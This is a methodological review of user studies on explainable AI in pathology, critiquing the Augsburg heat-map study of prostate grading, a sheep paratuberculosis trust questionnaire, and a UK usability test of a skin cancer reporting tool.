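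Selvaraju and colleagues observed a different drawback in guided backpropagation, whose maps look nearly the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. They made maps from photographs containing two kinds of object and asked 43 online workers which object each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% with a combination of it and Grad-CAM. If the maps for patterns 3 and 4 look the same, a pathologist can't use them to see why the software chose one pattern over the other.

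### Sessions, questions and ratings

Each session included one to five pathologists and lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and all took place between 19 April and 7 June 2023. One or two researchers supervised each session and answered questions about AI and the tool. Nine of the 15 participants had one to five years of experience in pathology. About half had never worked with AI in pathology (the paper gives the number as both seven and eight), and eight had at least heard of explainable AI.

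The screen showed four synchronised views of a slide. One was the bare slide and another showed the AI's classification, with green for normal tissue and yellow, orange and red for Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. The other two showed the explanation as heat maps. The "class-based overlay" displayed the map for one class at a time, in colours based on the Gleason ones, and left out tiles where the AI gave that class a probability below 0.3. The "general attention overlay" averaged the maps for all classes and ran from blue to red.

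For each slide, participants filled in one questionnaire section per method, in random order. Each section had items rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a choice between the two overlays, and space for comments. The participants then ranked the five methods by usefulness and answered eight general questions about the AI. Each participant evaluated between one and five slides from a set of ten, and together they completed 44 evaluations. That works out at roughly 20 to 30 minutes per slide, much slower than routine work.

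Grad-CAM++ had the highest ratings on the three questions where the methods differed significantly. The table lists mean ratings for the pixel-level methods where those ratings were significantly lower.

| Question, shortened | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Plain saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the marked areas match the regions of interest? | 3.95 | no significant difference | no significant difference | 3.30 |
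| Does the method mark them precisely? | 3.52 | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Is the explanation transparent and understandable? | 3.89 | no significant difference | 3.14 | 3.25 |

Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly. Participants ranked Grad-CAM++ first in 29 of the 44 evaluations (66%) and Grad-CAM second in 23 (52%). Integrated gradients most often came third and guided backpropagation fourth, but neither placement was significant. The saliency map came last in 20 evaluations. The written comments were more mixed. Grad-CAM++ received six positive and four negative comments, and Grad-CAM received eight of each, while the saliency map and integrated gradients received only negative ones.

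Even the winning method scored only halfway between "neutral" and "agree" for precision, which is understandable given its coarse grid. The pixel-level methods work at a much finer scale, yet their precision scores were just below neutral. These pathologists presumably considered a map precise if it showed a recognisable outline around a gland, which scattered dots don't provide.

On the general questions, participants agreed in 36 of the 44 answers that the explanations made the AI easier to understand, in 29 that they were helpful and in 27 that they improved trustworthiness. In 30 answers, they agreed that the AI simplified the evaluation. Pathologists who examined prostate slides more often tended to find the AI's classifications more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.63) and more helpful (0.57). But 13 of the 15 participants examined such slides either monthly or weekly, so these correlations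 are largely based on comparing seven people with six.

### Accurate slides and no comparison without heat maps

The researchers deliberately chose ten slides that the AI had graded with general accuracy, which makes the answers about trust hard to interpret. If the program has correctly found a tumour, a map of the tissue that influenced it will often fall on the tumour, and a pathologist will agree that it marks the region of interest. That agreement shows that the map is plausible, but not that it accurately reflects what the network used. The choice of slides also leaves open whether the participants would have trusted an equally tidy map over a wrong grade. If they would have, the rise in trust would be a danger. Manz and colleagues list detecting misclassifications as a question for further research.

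Selvaraju and colleagues had used a better test of trust when they introduced Grad-CAM, though with lay people and photographs. They took two networks, one known to be more accurate, and selected images that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four online workers saw a map from each network and judged which network was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2 where positive scores favoured the more accurate one. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone and 1.27 with Grad-CAM added. The trust question had a right answer, and the maps helped people find it. The Augsburg study had only one network and counted more trust as better, whether or not the network deserved it.

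Some participants apparently disagreed with the AI even on these slides, since they rated its scores as neither too high nor too low in only 29 of the 44 answers. It would be useful to know whether they found the explanations less helpful in the other 15. If a pathologist thinks the grade is wrong but finds the heat map as convincing as usual, the map has not helped to resolve the disagreement.

The study also had no condition without explanations. Participants who said the explanations improved trustworthiness had to imagine how far they would have trusted the tool with the coloured classification alone. People aren't good at such comparisons, and the researchers who had developed the tool were in the room. The pathology department had supplied and annotated the slides and helped to design the interface, so participants may have wished the project well. Manz and colleagues declare no conflicts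 of interest, and their own university's medical faculty paid for the study, but neither fact rules out reluctance to disappoint a colleague. A simple remedy would have been to show each participant a random half of the slides with the classification but no heat map, and to ask the same questions about trust in both cases.

Finally, Manz and colleagues did not score any diagnoses. They quote the ISO definition of usability, but their questionnaire covers only users' opinions. They could have asked each pathologist for a Gleason score before and after showing the overlays, then compared both scores with a reference panel's. They could also have measured time, which may be an obstacle. Müller and colleagues report that *DeepGleason* typically took 42 minutes to process one slide on a powerful workstation, including about 8 minutes for classification. The Augsburg participants did not have to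 wait because the researchers had generated the overlays in advance.

### Colours, overlays and an inverted heat map

The supervisors had asked the pathologists to think aloud, but they were too absorbed in the task to describe their thoughts in detail. The researchers still noticed that the pathologists found it hard to tell the AI's classification from its explanation. The colours added to the confusion because red meant pattern 5 in the classification view but "important to the network" in the general attention overlay. The pathologists tended to read red as malignant in both, even though the tissue most important to a network may be healthy.

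Participants preferred the class-based overlay in most evaluations, by 31 to 13 for Grad-CAM++ and 33 to 11 for Grad-CAM. Manz and colleagues attribute this partly to the familiar Gleason colours and the removal of unimportant areas. But these features also made the overlay resemble the classification. A class-based map for pattern 4 appeared only on tiles where the AI rated pattern 4 as reasonably likely, so a pathologist could use it just to see where the software had found pattern 4. Some of the preference for the overlay may therefore reflect how clearly it displayed the result rather than how well it explained it.

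Guided backpropagation was the exception, with votes split evenly between the two overlays. This fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change from class to class, which means a separate map for each class adds little. The even split is a small sign that participants were responding to real features of the displays.

A familiar or intuitive colour scheme may not lead to better diagnoses. Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, tested this in radiology with 16 physicians who looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. In an earlier study, a physician had suggested colouring each map by the AI's verdict, red for a fracture and blue for none. One group saw such maps, and the other saw conventional red-and-blue maps with the verdict in words. Accuracy was 4.9 percentage points higher with the conventional maps, and 9.7 points higher among less experienced physicians.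 The evidence is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.001 suggests. The groups differed in how they received the verdict as well as in the colours, and the analysis drew samples of 100 from the results of only 16 people. If each group had eight members, an ordinary *t*-test on an effect of the reported size would give a *p*-value of about 0.06. Still, the experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, which the Augsburg questionnaire could not, and the result went against the physician's intuition.

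Famiglini and colleagues also compared two levels of detail by using Grad-CAM on different layers of the network. Physicians were 4.1 percentage points more accurate with the finer maps than with the broader ones, although the two kinds of map accompanied different X-rays. The study was about fractures rather than glands, and a finer Grad-CAM map differs from a speckled saliency map. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that pathologists who prefer broad regions will also diagnose better with them.

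In the Augsburg study, the general attention overlay for Grad-CAM was accidentally inverted, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least. Selvaraju and colleagues describe making such a map deliberately, by reversing the sign of the gradients, to show which regions count against a class, but it is wrong when read as an ordinary heat map. The error became an unplanned test of how closely people look at heat maps, and Grad-CAM still finished second of the five methods.

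Manz and colleagues infer that pathologists clearly prefer methods that highlight wider regions. A more troubling possibility is that pathologists give good ratings to any smooth, confident-looking map, whatever it marks. The study can't establish this, because Grad-CAM's class-based overlay was on the screen at the same time, was apparently correct, and was preferred in three-quarters of the evaluations. Participants may have based their ranking on that overlay and paid little attention to the inverted one. Some of the eight negative comments on Grad-CAM may even have been about the inverted map. The accidental inversion is still suggestive, and it would be easy to repeat on purpose by showing each pathologist correct and inverted maps from the same method, one at a time and without labels, to see whether the ratings differ.

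The paper does not explain the inversion. AUCMEDI's *GradCAM* code suggests one possible cause, though this is conjecture and the version in use in 2023 may have been different. The code omits the step that sets negative values to zero, and it rescales every map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Class probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises the winning class lowers the others, and the maps for the losing classes tend to be negatives of the winner's map. With six classes, as in *DeepGleason*, a cell that scores 1 for the winner and 0 for the five losers averages 0.17, while a cell that scores 0 for the winner and 1 for the losers averages 0.83. Averaging the maps would then give the general overlay its hottest colour on the least important tissue. AUCMEDI's code for Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, which might explain why its overlay was not inverted.

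### Forty-four answers from fifteen people

The 44 answers came from 15 people, though a reader could take "27 of 44 answers" to mean 44 separate opinions. People who evaluated five slides counted five times as much as those who evaluated one. Judging from the published totals, the 27 answers that explanations improved trustworthiness could have come from as few as six pathologists or from all 15.

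If the 44 answers were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around 27/44, or 61%, would run from about 47% to 76%. But a pathologist who finds heat maps reassuring on one slide will probably find them reassuring on the next. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, which is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. The effective number of independent answers is

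*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of answers, *m* the average number per person and *ρ* the correlation. The paper does not report *ρ*. Assuming a value of 0.5, and with *m* = 44/15 = 2.93, the 44 answers are worth about 22, and the interval widens to between 41% and 82%. If everyone always gave the same answer, there would be only 15 independent answers and the interval would be 37% to 86%.

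The correction weakens the claim that a majority found the explanations helpful. For 29 of 44 (66%), the simple interval runs from 52% to 80%, which excludes an even split, but with the same assumed correlation it widens to 46% to 86%, which includes one. Both calculations also treat the participants as a random sample of pathologists, but the participants were the entire staff of one department that had helped to build the tool.

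The comparison of the five methods has a related problem. Manz and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings for a question from lowest to highest and checks whether some methods have higher average ranks than others. It suits ratings because it uses only their order, but it assumes that every rating is independent. Here, 15 people produced 220 ratings per question (44 evaluations of five methods). Someone who dislikes speckled maps and evaluates five slides gives each speckled method five low ratings, which the test counts as separate evidence. This can make the *p*-values too small.

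The test also ignores that the same person rated all five methods on the same slide, which can have the opposite effect. If a lenient pathologist gives two methods 5 and 4, a moderate one gives them 4 and 3, and a strict one gives them 3 and 2, all three prefer the first method by one point. A test that disregards who gave which rating compares 5, 4 and 3 with 4, 3 and 2. Because these groups largely overlap, it may miss the unanimous preference. The published averages don't show which of the two errors was larger. The chi-squared test of the rankings has both problems too, because when a pathologist ranks one method first, the others can't be first.

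For the correlations with prostate experience, the researchers seem to have treated each pathologist, rather than each answer, as one observation. The *p*-values (0.011 for a correlation of 0.63 and 0.027 for 0.57) are what one would expect from 15 observations, not 44. They could have done the same for the ratings by averaging each pathologist's scores for each method, which would give a table of 15 rows and five columns. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each row, would then account for the same pathologists having rated every method.

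A mixed ordinal model would make fuller use of the data. It estimates the odds that a rating exceeds a given level *r*, such as "neutral", from several components:

log-odds(rating above *r*) = method + person + person's taste for the method + slide − threshold *r*

The researchers are interested in the method component. The person component accounts for general leniency, and the next one accounts for a person's lasting liking or dislike for a particular kind of map, so that five ratings from one enthusiast are not treated as ratings from five enthusiasts. The slide component accounts for slides on which every method looks good. Separate thresholds allow the step from "neutral" to "agree" to differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", whereas calculating an average such as 3.95 treats them as equal. With 15 people the estimates would be rough, and Grad-CAM++ might well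 keep its lead over the pixel-level methods. Manz and colleagues offer their data on request, so other researchers could check whether it does.

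## Trust questionnaires in a study of sheep paratuberculosis

Researchers who use an established questionnaire can compare their results with those of other studies and rely on whatever evidence exists that the questions work. Yiğit, Şengöz and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis of Paratuberculosis in Histopathological Images Based on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had ten veterinary pathologists use two established scales to rate an AI system that detects a gut infection in sheep. They concluded that they had built "a competent and explainable diagnostic tool". But the scale they present as a measure of satisfaction with explanations is mostly about trust in the software, and they did not measure whether the tool helped anyone make a diagnosis.

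### Ten participants and one round of diagnosis

Paratuberculosis is a chronic bacterial disease of ruminants that inflames and thickens the gut wall. Inexperienced pathologists can miss it because the early stages have no specific signs. Yiğit and colleagues collected gut samples from 20 infected and 20 healthy sheep, confirmed the infections with a stain that reveals the bacteria, and made 520 microscope images. They trained three neural networks to sort the images into diseased and healthy, and the best network classified 98% of the test images correctly. Each sheep supplied 13 images on average, and the paper does not report whether images of the same animal appeared in both the training and the test set. Such overlap would have made the test too easy. The researchers then made heat maps for the best network with Grad-CAM, the method that came second in Augsburg.

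The participants had an average of 10.3 years of experience, and two of them had worked with AI. The paper thanks pathologists at Burdur Mehmet Akif Ersoy University, where two of the authors work, so at least some participants were probably rating a colleague's project. They heard a talk on AI and computer vision, then viewed four presentations of the disease and wrote down what they thought it was, which took 3 minutes and 44 seconds in all. Three named the disease correctly, and the other seven gave a wrong answer or none.

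This result suggests that the participants could have benefited from help, but the paper reports no second round of diagnosis after they had seen the heat maps. Their 30% is not comparable with the network's 98%, because they had to name a disease unprompted, while the network only had to choose between "diseased" and "healthy". A second round would have been easy to score, since the bacterial stain had already established which sheep were infected. With one answer per person, an exact test would have reached significance at the usual 5% level only if at least six of the seven participants who were wrong had switched to the right diagnosis and none of the three who were right had switched away from it. Attributing such a gain to the heat maps would also have required the comparison missing in Augsburg, in which some participants see the network's result without a heat map.

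Yiğit and colleagues nevertheless write that their results "greatly help pathologists in the diagnosis of paratuberculosis". They also say the survey showed that the network focused on the correct places, but none of the 19 questions they print is about where the heat maps pointed.

### What the nineteen questions asked

Four of the questions come from a trust scale that Cahour and Forzy published in 2009 for a study of cruise control in cars. The average ratings were 3.9 for confidence in the system, 4.5 for predictability, 4.0 for reliability and safety, and 5.1 for efficiency. The paper gives a mean of 4.33 for the whole scale and 3.51 for the other scale, which has 15 items. The two means are not directly comparable because the scales seem to have different ranges. The Cahour-Forzy scale normally runs from 1 to 7, and a mean of 5.1 rules out a five-point version, whereas the 15 items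 seem to run from 1 to 5. Converted to a range of 0 to 100, the means are about 56 and 63, so the 15-item scale had the more favourable ratings. Both means are only slightly above the midpoint, so they modestly support the researchers' view that pathologists found the heat maps "sufficient and useful".

For the 15-item scale, Yiğit and colleagues cite work by Hoffman and his co-authors. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, published two scales of eight items each, both rated from 1 to 5. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers whether the explanation makes clear how the software works, is satisfying, detailed and complete, shows how to use the software and how accurate it is, serves the user's goals, and helps the user judge when to trust the software. Every item mentions the explanation. Their trust scale concerns the software itself and does not mention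 explanations at all. It is the trust scale that reappears in the sheep study, under the name of the satisfaction scale:

| Statement in the sheep study, shortened | Mean | Item in Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I trust the AI system; it works well | 3.6 | I am confident in the tool; it works well |
| 2. Its outputs are very predictable | 3.4 | Its outputs are very predictable |
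| 3. It is very reliable; I can always count on it | 2.8 | It is very reliable; I can count on it to be correct |
| 4. When I trust it, I feel confident of getting right answers | 3.0 | I feel safe that I will get the right answers |
| 5. It is efficient because it works very fast | 4.0 | It is efficient in that it works very quickly |
| 6. I am cautious about AI | 4.1 | I am wary of the tool |
| 7. AI can analyse tissue images better than a novice | 4.1 | It can do the task better than a novice |
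| 8. I prefer to use the AI system to make decisions | 3.9 | I like using the system for decision making |
| 9. AI covers all the information relevant to my decision | 2.5 | none |
| 10. AI helps me make faster decisions | 3.4 | none |
| 11. "EAI" helps me to decide | 3.5 | none |
| 12. Detection and uptime are good overall | 3.8 | none |
| 13. The model can be part of a wider health system, such as the Internet of Things | 4.2 | none |
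| 14. The system can be used in further treatment and diagnosis | 4.0 | none |
| 15. The model is not good at diagnosing diseases from tissue | 2.8 | none |

Only statement 11 seems to refer to explainable AI, and no statement mentions a heat map. Several statements are about AI in general. Participants gave their highest rating to the idea of connecting the model to the Internet of Things, about which veterinary pathologists have no special knowledge, and their lowest to the claim that AI covers all the relevant information. They were also close to neutral on the statement that the model was bad at diagnosis, which comes closest to addressing the paper's main claim.

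Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving both the Cahour-Forzy scale and their own trust scale to people who have considerable experience of a system, not straight after an explanation. The participants had watched a presentation, and there is no sign that they ever operated the software, so they could hardly have known its uptime.

### Construct validity

A construct is something that researchers can't observe directly and must infer, such as trust or satisfaction. A scale has construct validity if it measures the intended construct, covers its different aspects, and doesn't mainly measure something else. The 15-item scale includes questions about speed, uptime and the Internet of Things. If the researchers had shown the same network without its heat maps, satisfaction with the explanation should have fallen sharply, but participants would have had no reason to change their answers to those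 questions. A high total could therefore come from someone who liked the software but found its heat maps useless.

The real satisfaction scale would have been a better choice, although the evidence for it is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI, mostly computer scientists and other researchers, which items were essential or useful, and dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The scale's eight items, worth at most 5 points each, can't total more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a longer version or a different scoring method. A later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*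 (2023), adds that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) have since tested the trust scale on a much larger scale in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. They showed 1,485 online participants videos of a chatbot or a self-driving car that behaved either well or badly. On the five-point scale, trust in the chatbot averaged 3.55 when it behaved well and 1.73 when it behaved badly, while trust in the car averaged 3.14 and 1.65. This is good evidence that the eight items respond to trustworthiness, at least when failures are obvious, but a misclassified piece of gut tissue is much harder to notice. Scharowski and colleagues also warn that a scale must be checked again after any change to its wording, and the sheep study changed the wording and added seven statements.

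Researchers can measure trust and satisfaction separately. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction items and a different questionnaire for trust, so participants could report being satisfied with an explanation that reduced their trust in the software. This would be desirable if the software were poor.

### Cronbach's alpha

Yiğit and colleagues support their scales with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. For *k* items,

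*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If two items each have a variance of 1 and each respondent gives the same answer to both, the total has a variance of 4, and Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. The sheep study reports an alpha of 0.63 for the Cahour-Forzy scale and 0.75 for the 15-item scale, and calls both acceptable, though many researchers want at least 0.7.

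Alpha also rises with the number of items, which makes the 15-item scale look better than it is. If the items vary about equally, alpha depends only on *k* and the average correlation *r* between items:

*α* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

An alpha of 0.63 from four items implies an average correlation between items of 0.30, while 0.75 from fifteen items implies only 0.17. If the 15-item scale had only four items with the same average correlation, its alpha would be 0.44. All these figures are very uncertain because there were so few respondents. On standard assumptions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.03 to 0.90.

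Even a high and precise alpha would not show that a scale measures the right thing. Three statements that the software is fast, that it is quick and that it never keeps the user waiting would probably have a high alpha, but they would not measure satisfaction with a heat map. Scharowski and colleagues tested an older 12-item trust scale that researchers often use for AI. After they dropped two items, the trust items had an alpha of 0.96 and the distrust items had an alpha of 0.86. However, the original model, in which all 12 items measure a single construct, fitted the answers poorly. They concluded that the scale measures something accurately, but that it is unclear whether it measures trust.

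In the sheep study, alpha even helps to show that the two scales overlap. Yiğit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.748 between them and describe trust as having a "significant positive effect" on explanation satisfaction. But both scales contain questions about confidence, predictability, reliability and efficiency, so a strong correlation is what one would expect. Unreliable answers weaken correlations, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

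0.748 / √(0.63 × 0.75) = 1.09

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the excess must come from the small sample or the correction's assumptions. Still, the result gives no reason to think the scales measure different things, let alone that one influences the other.

### Reverse-worded items and a mean that does not add up

Agreeing with two of the 15 statements expresses a criticism or at least a reservation. One is "I am cautious about artificial intelligence", and the other says the model is not good at diagnosis. Questionnaires include such items partly to catch people who agree with everything. Before calculating a total, researchers have to reverse the ratings for these items, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each rating from 6. The mean for caution then changes from 4.1 to 1.9, and the mean for poor diagnosis changes from 2.8 to 3.2.

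The paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed the items. Averaging the printed item means gives 3.54 without reversal and 3.42 with it. The published mean, 3.51, is closer to the unreversed figure, but that isn't enough to conclude that they forgot to reverse the items. The four Cahour-Forzy items all run in the same direction, yet they average 4.375 instead of the published 4.33, so something other than reversal can cause a mismatch of this size.

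Missing answers are a likely cause. The regression in the paper has an *F* statistic of 8.88, and for a correlation *r* among *n* people

*F* = (*n* − 2) × *r*² / (1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.748 this gives *n* = 9, whereas ten people would have produced an *F* of about 10.2. The paper also reports separate means on the 15-item scale for participants with up to four years of experience (3.27) and with five or more (3.82). Five people in the first group and four in the second would give an overall mean of 3.51, the published value. So one person was probably left out of the scale mean, perhaps for skipping a question, but still counted in most of the item means. That person's average would be about 3.8 if the researchers did not reverse the items and about 2.6 if they did. Both are ordinary scores, so the published figures can't show whether the items were reversed.

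The difference between 3.42 and 3.54 would hardly change anyone's opinion of the tool. Failing to reverse-score the negative statements could have a larger effect on alpha, lowering it because those statements would tend to correlate negatively with the rest.

Negative items cause difficulties even when researchers score them correctly. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, cite evidence that if only 10% of respondents overlook the negative wording, a scale can appear to measure two constructs instead of one. Careful respondents may also disagree with the researchers about what counts as an opposite, especially across cultures. In the sheep study, Hoffman and colleagues' item "I am wary of the tool" became a statement about being cautious towards AI in general, and caution is a virtue in a pathologist. Someone who trusts a program and still checks its results could sincerely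 agree with both "I trust the system" and "I am cautious". The original wording is also ambiguous. Hoffman and colleagues took it from the older 12-item scale, and Scharowski and colleagues recommended dropping it from that scale because they found that it was related almost equally to trust and distrust.

### Questionnaires for usability, causability and acceptance

Studies like this one could also use three other kinds of standard questionnaire. The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986, has ten statements about topics such as complexity, ease of use and the need for technical support. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapted the idea for explanations in the System Causability Scale. Its ten statements include "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and others about the level of detail, inconsistencies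 and how quickly explanations arrive. Technology acceptance questionnaires go back to a model that Fred Davis published in 1989. The original versions have six items on perceived usefulness, such as whether a system would improve the user's job performance, and six on perceived ease of use. Later versions add topics such as colleagues' expectations and support at work, and many ask whether people intend to use the system.

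These questionnaires use different scoring methods, and a number that looks good on one may be mediocre on another:

| Questionnaire | Scoring | Score if every answer is neutral | Score if someone gives the highest rating to every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | Odd items count as rating − 1, even items as 5 − rating; the sum is multiplied by 2.5 | 50 out of 100 | 50 out of 100 |
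| System Causability Scale | Sum of the ratings divided by 50 | 0.60 out of 1 | 1.00 out of 1 |
| Technology acceptance, original form | Average for each topic, usually from 1 to 7 | 4 out of 7 | 7 out of 7 |

Half of the System Usability Scale's items are worded negatively, so agreeing with every item does not inflate the score. Scores are easily misread as percentages. The average across all kinds of products is about 68. *AI System Usability and Learning Engagement in Nursing Simulation* reports a mean item rating of 3.26 out of 5, which sounds mildly favourable but corresponds to a score of 56.4, below that average.

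The scale has been used for decades, but none of its items concerns whether the system's results are correct. A study of melanoma detection in primary care, *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, shows why researchers should measure both usability and accuracy. Fifteen doctors gave an AI tool an average usability score of 84.8, close to the level often called excellent. When they assessed images of skin lesions with and without the tool, it raised their sensitivity to melanoma from 55% to 91%. Their specificity was only 48% with the tool and 42% without it, so they still raised many false alarms. The usability score could not have revealed either result. The sheep study did not compare performance with and without AI.

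The evidence for the System Causability Scale is much weaker. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated it with a single doctor, who gave a score of 0.86 to a formula that estimates the risk of heart disease from a few measurements. The scale records whether users feel they understand, but causability requires actual understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* also suggests that the scale mixes the quality of the explanations and the user's satisfaction with them.

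In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) reworded the usability items and used both scales to evaluate their own web tool for predicting tongue cancer recurrence. The tool scored 0.74 for causability, and they recommend that developers retrain and rebuild any tool that scores below 0.5. They do not show that this threshold separates good explanations from bad ones, and someone who answered "neutral" to every causability item would score 0.60.

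Only one of their 11 respondents was a pathologist. The others were eight researchers, a radiologist and a surgeon. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which presents an Italian translation of the causability scale, describes all 11 as pathologists and so overstates how many pathologists had tried the scale.

Davis tested his acceptance questionnaire on office workers and business students, who rated programs such as e-mail and graphics software. Users of such programs can usually see whether a document has come out right, so they have some basis for believing that a program improves their work. A pathologist who never learns the true diagnosis has much less basis for believing this about an AI explanation. Results from office software therefore can't show that the usefulness items work for AI explanations in pathology.

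The comparisons suggested for Augsburg, with inverted heat maps and with none, could also help to validate these questionnaires for pathologists. If the questionnaires are valid, scores for satisfaction with the explanation should be highest when the heat maps are correct, and scores for trust should fall when the network performs badly. Researchers could also add a prediction task, which *Measures for explainable AI* recommends as one way to find out what users understand. The paper suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for such a task, about as many as took part in the sheep study.

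## A skin cancer reporting tool whose errors blocked the acceptability test

The veterinary pathologists in the sheep study had apparently only watched the software they rated. In *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, Alvarado, Magee and colleagues (2025) had pathologists use an AI tool to write a report, and recorded what they did and said, to learn whether the tool was easy to use and whether it was acceptable. The researchers found many faults that made it hard to use, but concluded that they could not properly assess its acceptability because participants mostly talked about the AI's mistakes in the case in front of them.

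### Twelve pathologists and one case

The tool, called the AI pathology assistant, helps pathologists report basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancers. The report has to cover a fixed list of items, including the margins between the tumour and the edges of the removed tissue, and whether cancer has invaded the space around nerves (perineural invasion). The tool analyses the slide images, fills in the items, and marks the images with measurement lines and with circles around structures the pathologist should check for invasion. The pathologist then confirms, rejects or changes each item. The aim is to produce the same report a pathologist would write unaided, in less time.

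A company called HeteroGenius is developing the tool, according to the study's entry in a British registry, the Health Research Authority's *HeteroGenius AI Pathology Assistant*. Magee, a co-author of the paper, founded the company in 2014, according to the University of Leeds staff profile *Derek Magee*. The paper doesn't mention the company, though its findings don't favor the product.

Twelve pathologists from seven UK hospitals took part: eight generalist consultants, one consultant who specialised in skin, and three trainees. A researcher showed them how the tool worked. They then used it to report a squamous cell carcinoma with five images while thinking aloud, and gave a short interview afterwards.

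### Faults in the interface, the workflow and the AI

Some interface faults would have annoyed participants even if the AI had made no errors. Clicking an "X" confirmed an item, although most people expect an X to delete. The cursor moved by itself, and the same pop-up message kept returning and required an answer. Some entries typed by pathologists reverted to the AI's original values. This looks like the most dangerous of these faults, because an error that a pathologist had corrected could still end up in the final report.

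The pathologists also complained about how the tool made them work. They normally judge a margin by eye and draw one line. The tool required them to extend border lines and draw several, which one participant said was "for the sake of the algorithm, not for the sake of me". They could draw lines only when they had selected certain report items, and they could not rotate the image as in their usual viewers. One pathologist expected such a case to take no more than five minutes in normal practice, and thought the tool made a simple task difficult. The study reports no timings to compare with this estimate.

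The AI itself also made mistakes. It measured the peripheral margin, at the side edges of the tissue, in an image that contained no cancer. Many of the marks meant to help with perineural invasion were not on nerves, and pathologists often ignored them and searched on their own.

The three kinds of fault made each other worse. Participants had to draw all those lines because the AI got the margin wrong, when they could have just confirmed a correct one. The wrong margin would also have mattered less if it had been easy to correct.

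### Marks on the image as evidence for the report

The measurement lines and circles are simple explanations, since they show where an entry in the report came from. Pathologists quickly noticed that the margin measurement was wrong, presumably because they could see the line on an image without cancer. A figure in millimetres alone would have given them much less reason to suspect an error. But noticing the error probably lowered their opinion of the tool, so a poor acceptability rating can be partly due to an explanation that helped pathologists find a mistake.

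Negative findings are harder to check than positive ones, because a pathologist can confirm perineural invasion from one spot but has to look at every nerve to rule it out. The AI reported no perineural invasion in this case, and one pathologist wanted to check that closely. Circles could save time here if they covered all the nerves and little else. Suppose a case contains 20 nerves. If the software circles all of them and five other structures, the pathologist has 25 places to inspect. If it circles 12 nerves and 40 other structures, the pathologist has 52 places to inspect and eight nerves still to find, so it is quicker to ignore the circles. Alvarado and colleagues report the superfluous marks but not whether the software missed any nerves, which would be a more serious error.

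### Why accuracy and acceptability are hard to separate

Alvarado and colleagues had hoped to learn whether pre-filled reports and marked images could be useful in general, and they partly did. Participants all used separate systems for viewing images and writing reports, and they welcomed having both in a single system. One participant also liked the pre-filled items, because the Word template at their hospital required constant adding and deleting.

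Whether the errors blocked the test also depends on what acceptability means. In the framework of Sekhon and colleagues, perceived effectiveness and effort are both components of acceptability, so participants who disliked an inaccurate and laborious tool were judging its acceptability. The study gives a fairly clear answer about the version they experienced, but the errors obscured whether pathologists would accept a later version that was usually right.

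Accuracy is a confounder here because its effect is mixed up with the effect the researchers want to measure. A pathologist's opinion depends on the idea of the tool, its interface and the accuracy of its output. The study used one version of the tool and one case, so none of these varied, and a poor opinion could mean either a bad idea or a good idea badly executed. Recruiting 100 more pathologists would not help, because they would all see the same errors.

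Choosing cases on which the AI does well, as the Augsburg researchers did, biases the result upward. Suppose pathologists would rate a tool 4.5 out of 5 after cases it gets right and 2.0 after cases it gets wrong. If it gets 80% of routine cases right, its average rating in routine use would be 4.0. A study using only cases the tool gets right would report 4.5, and a study using a single case it gets wrong would report 2.0.

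An experiment outside medicine shows how strongly accuracy can influence ratings. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed answers from 286 people who judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a program's verdicts. Depending on the version, the program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted the words that had influenced it, random words or nothing. Average trust was between 2.7 and 3.0 for the most accurate version, between 2.2 and 2.6 for the middle one and about 2.0 for the least accurate. Explanations never raised these scores and sometimes lowered them.

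When the best program was wrong, participants who saw faithful highlights changed a correct answer to the program's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% for those who saw no highlights. Yet the people with highlights had reported less trust. The percentages are rough because each person had only about one opportunity to make this change.

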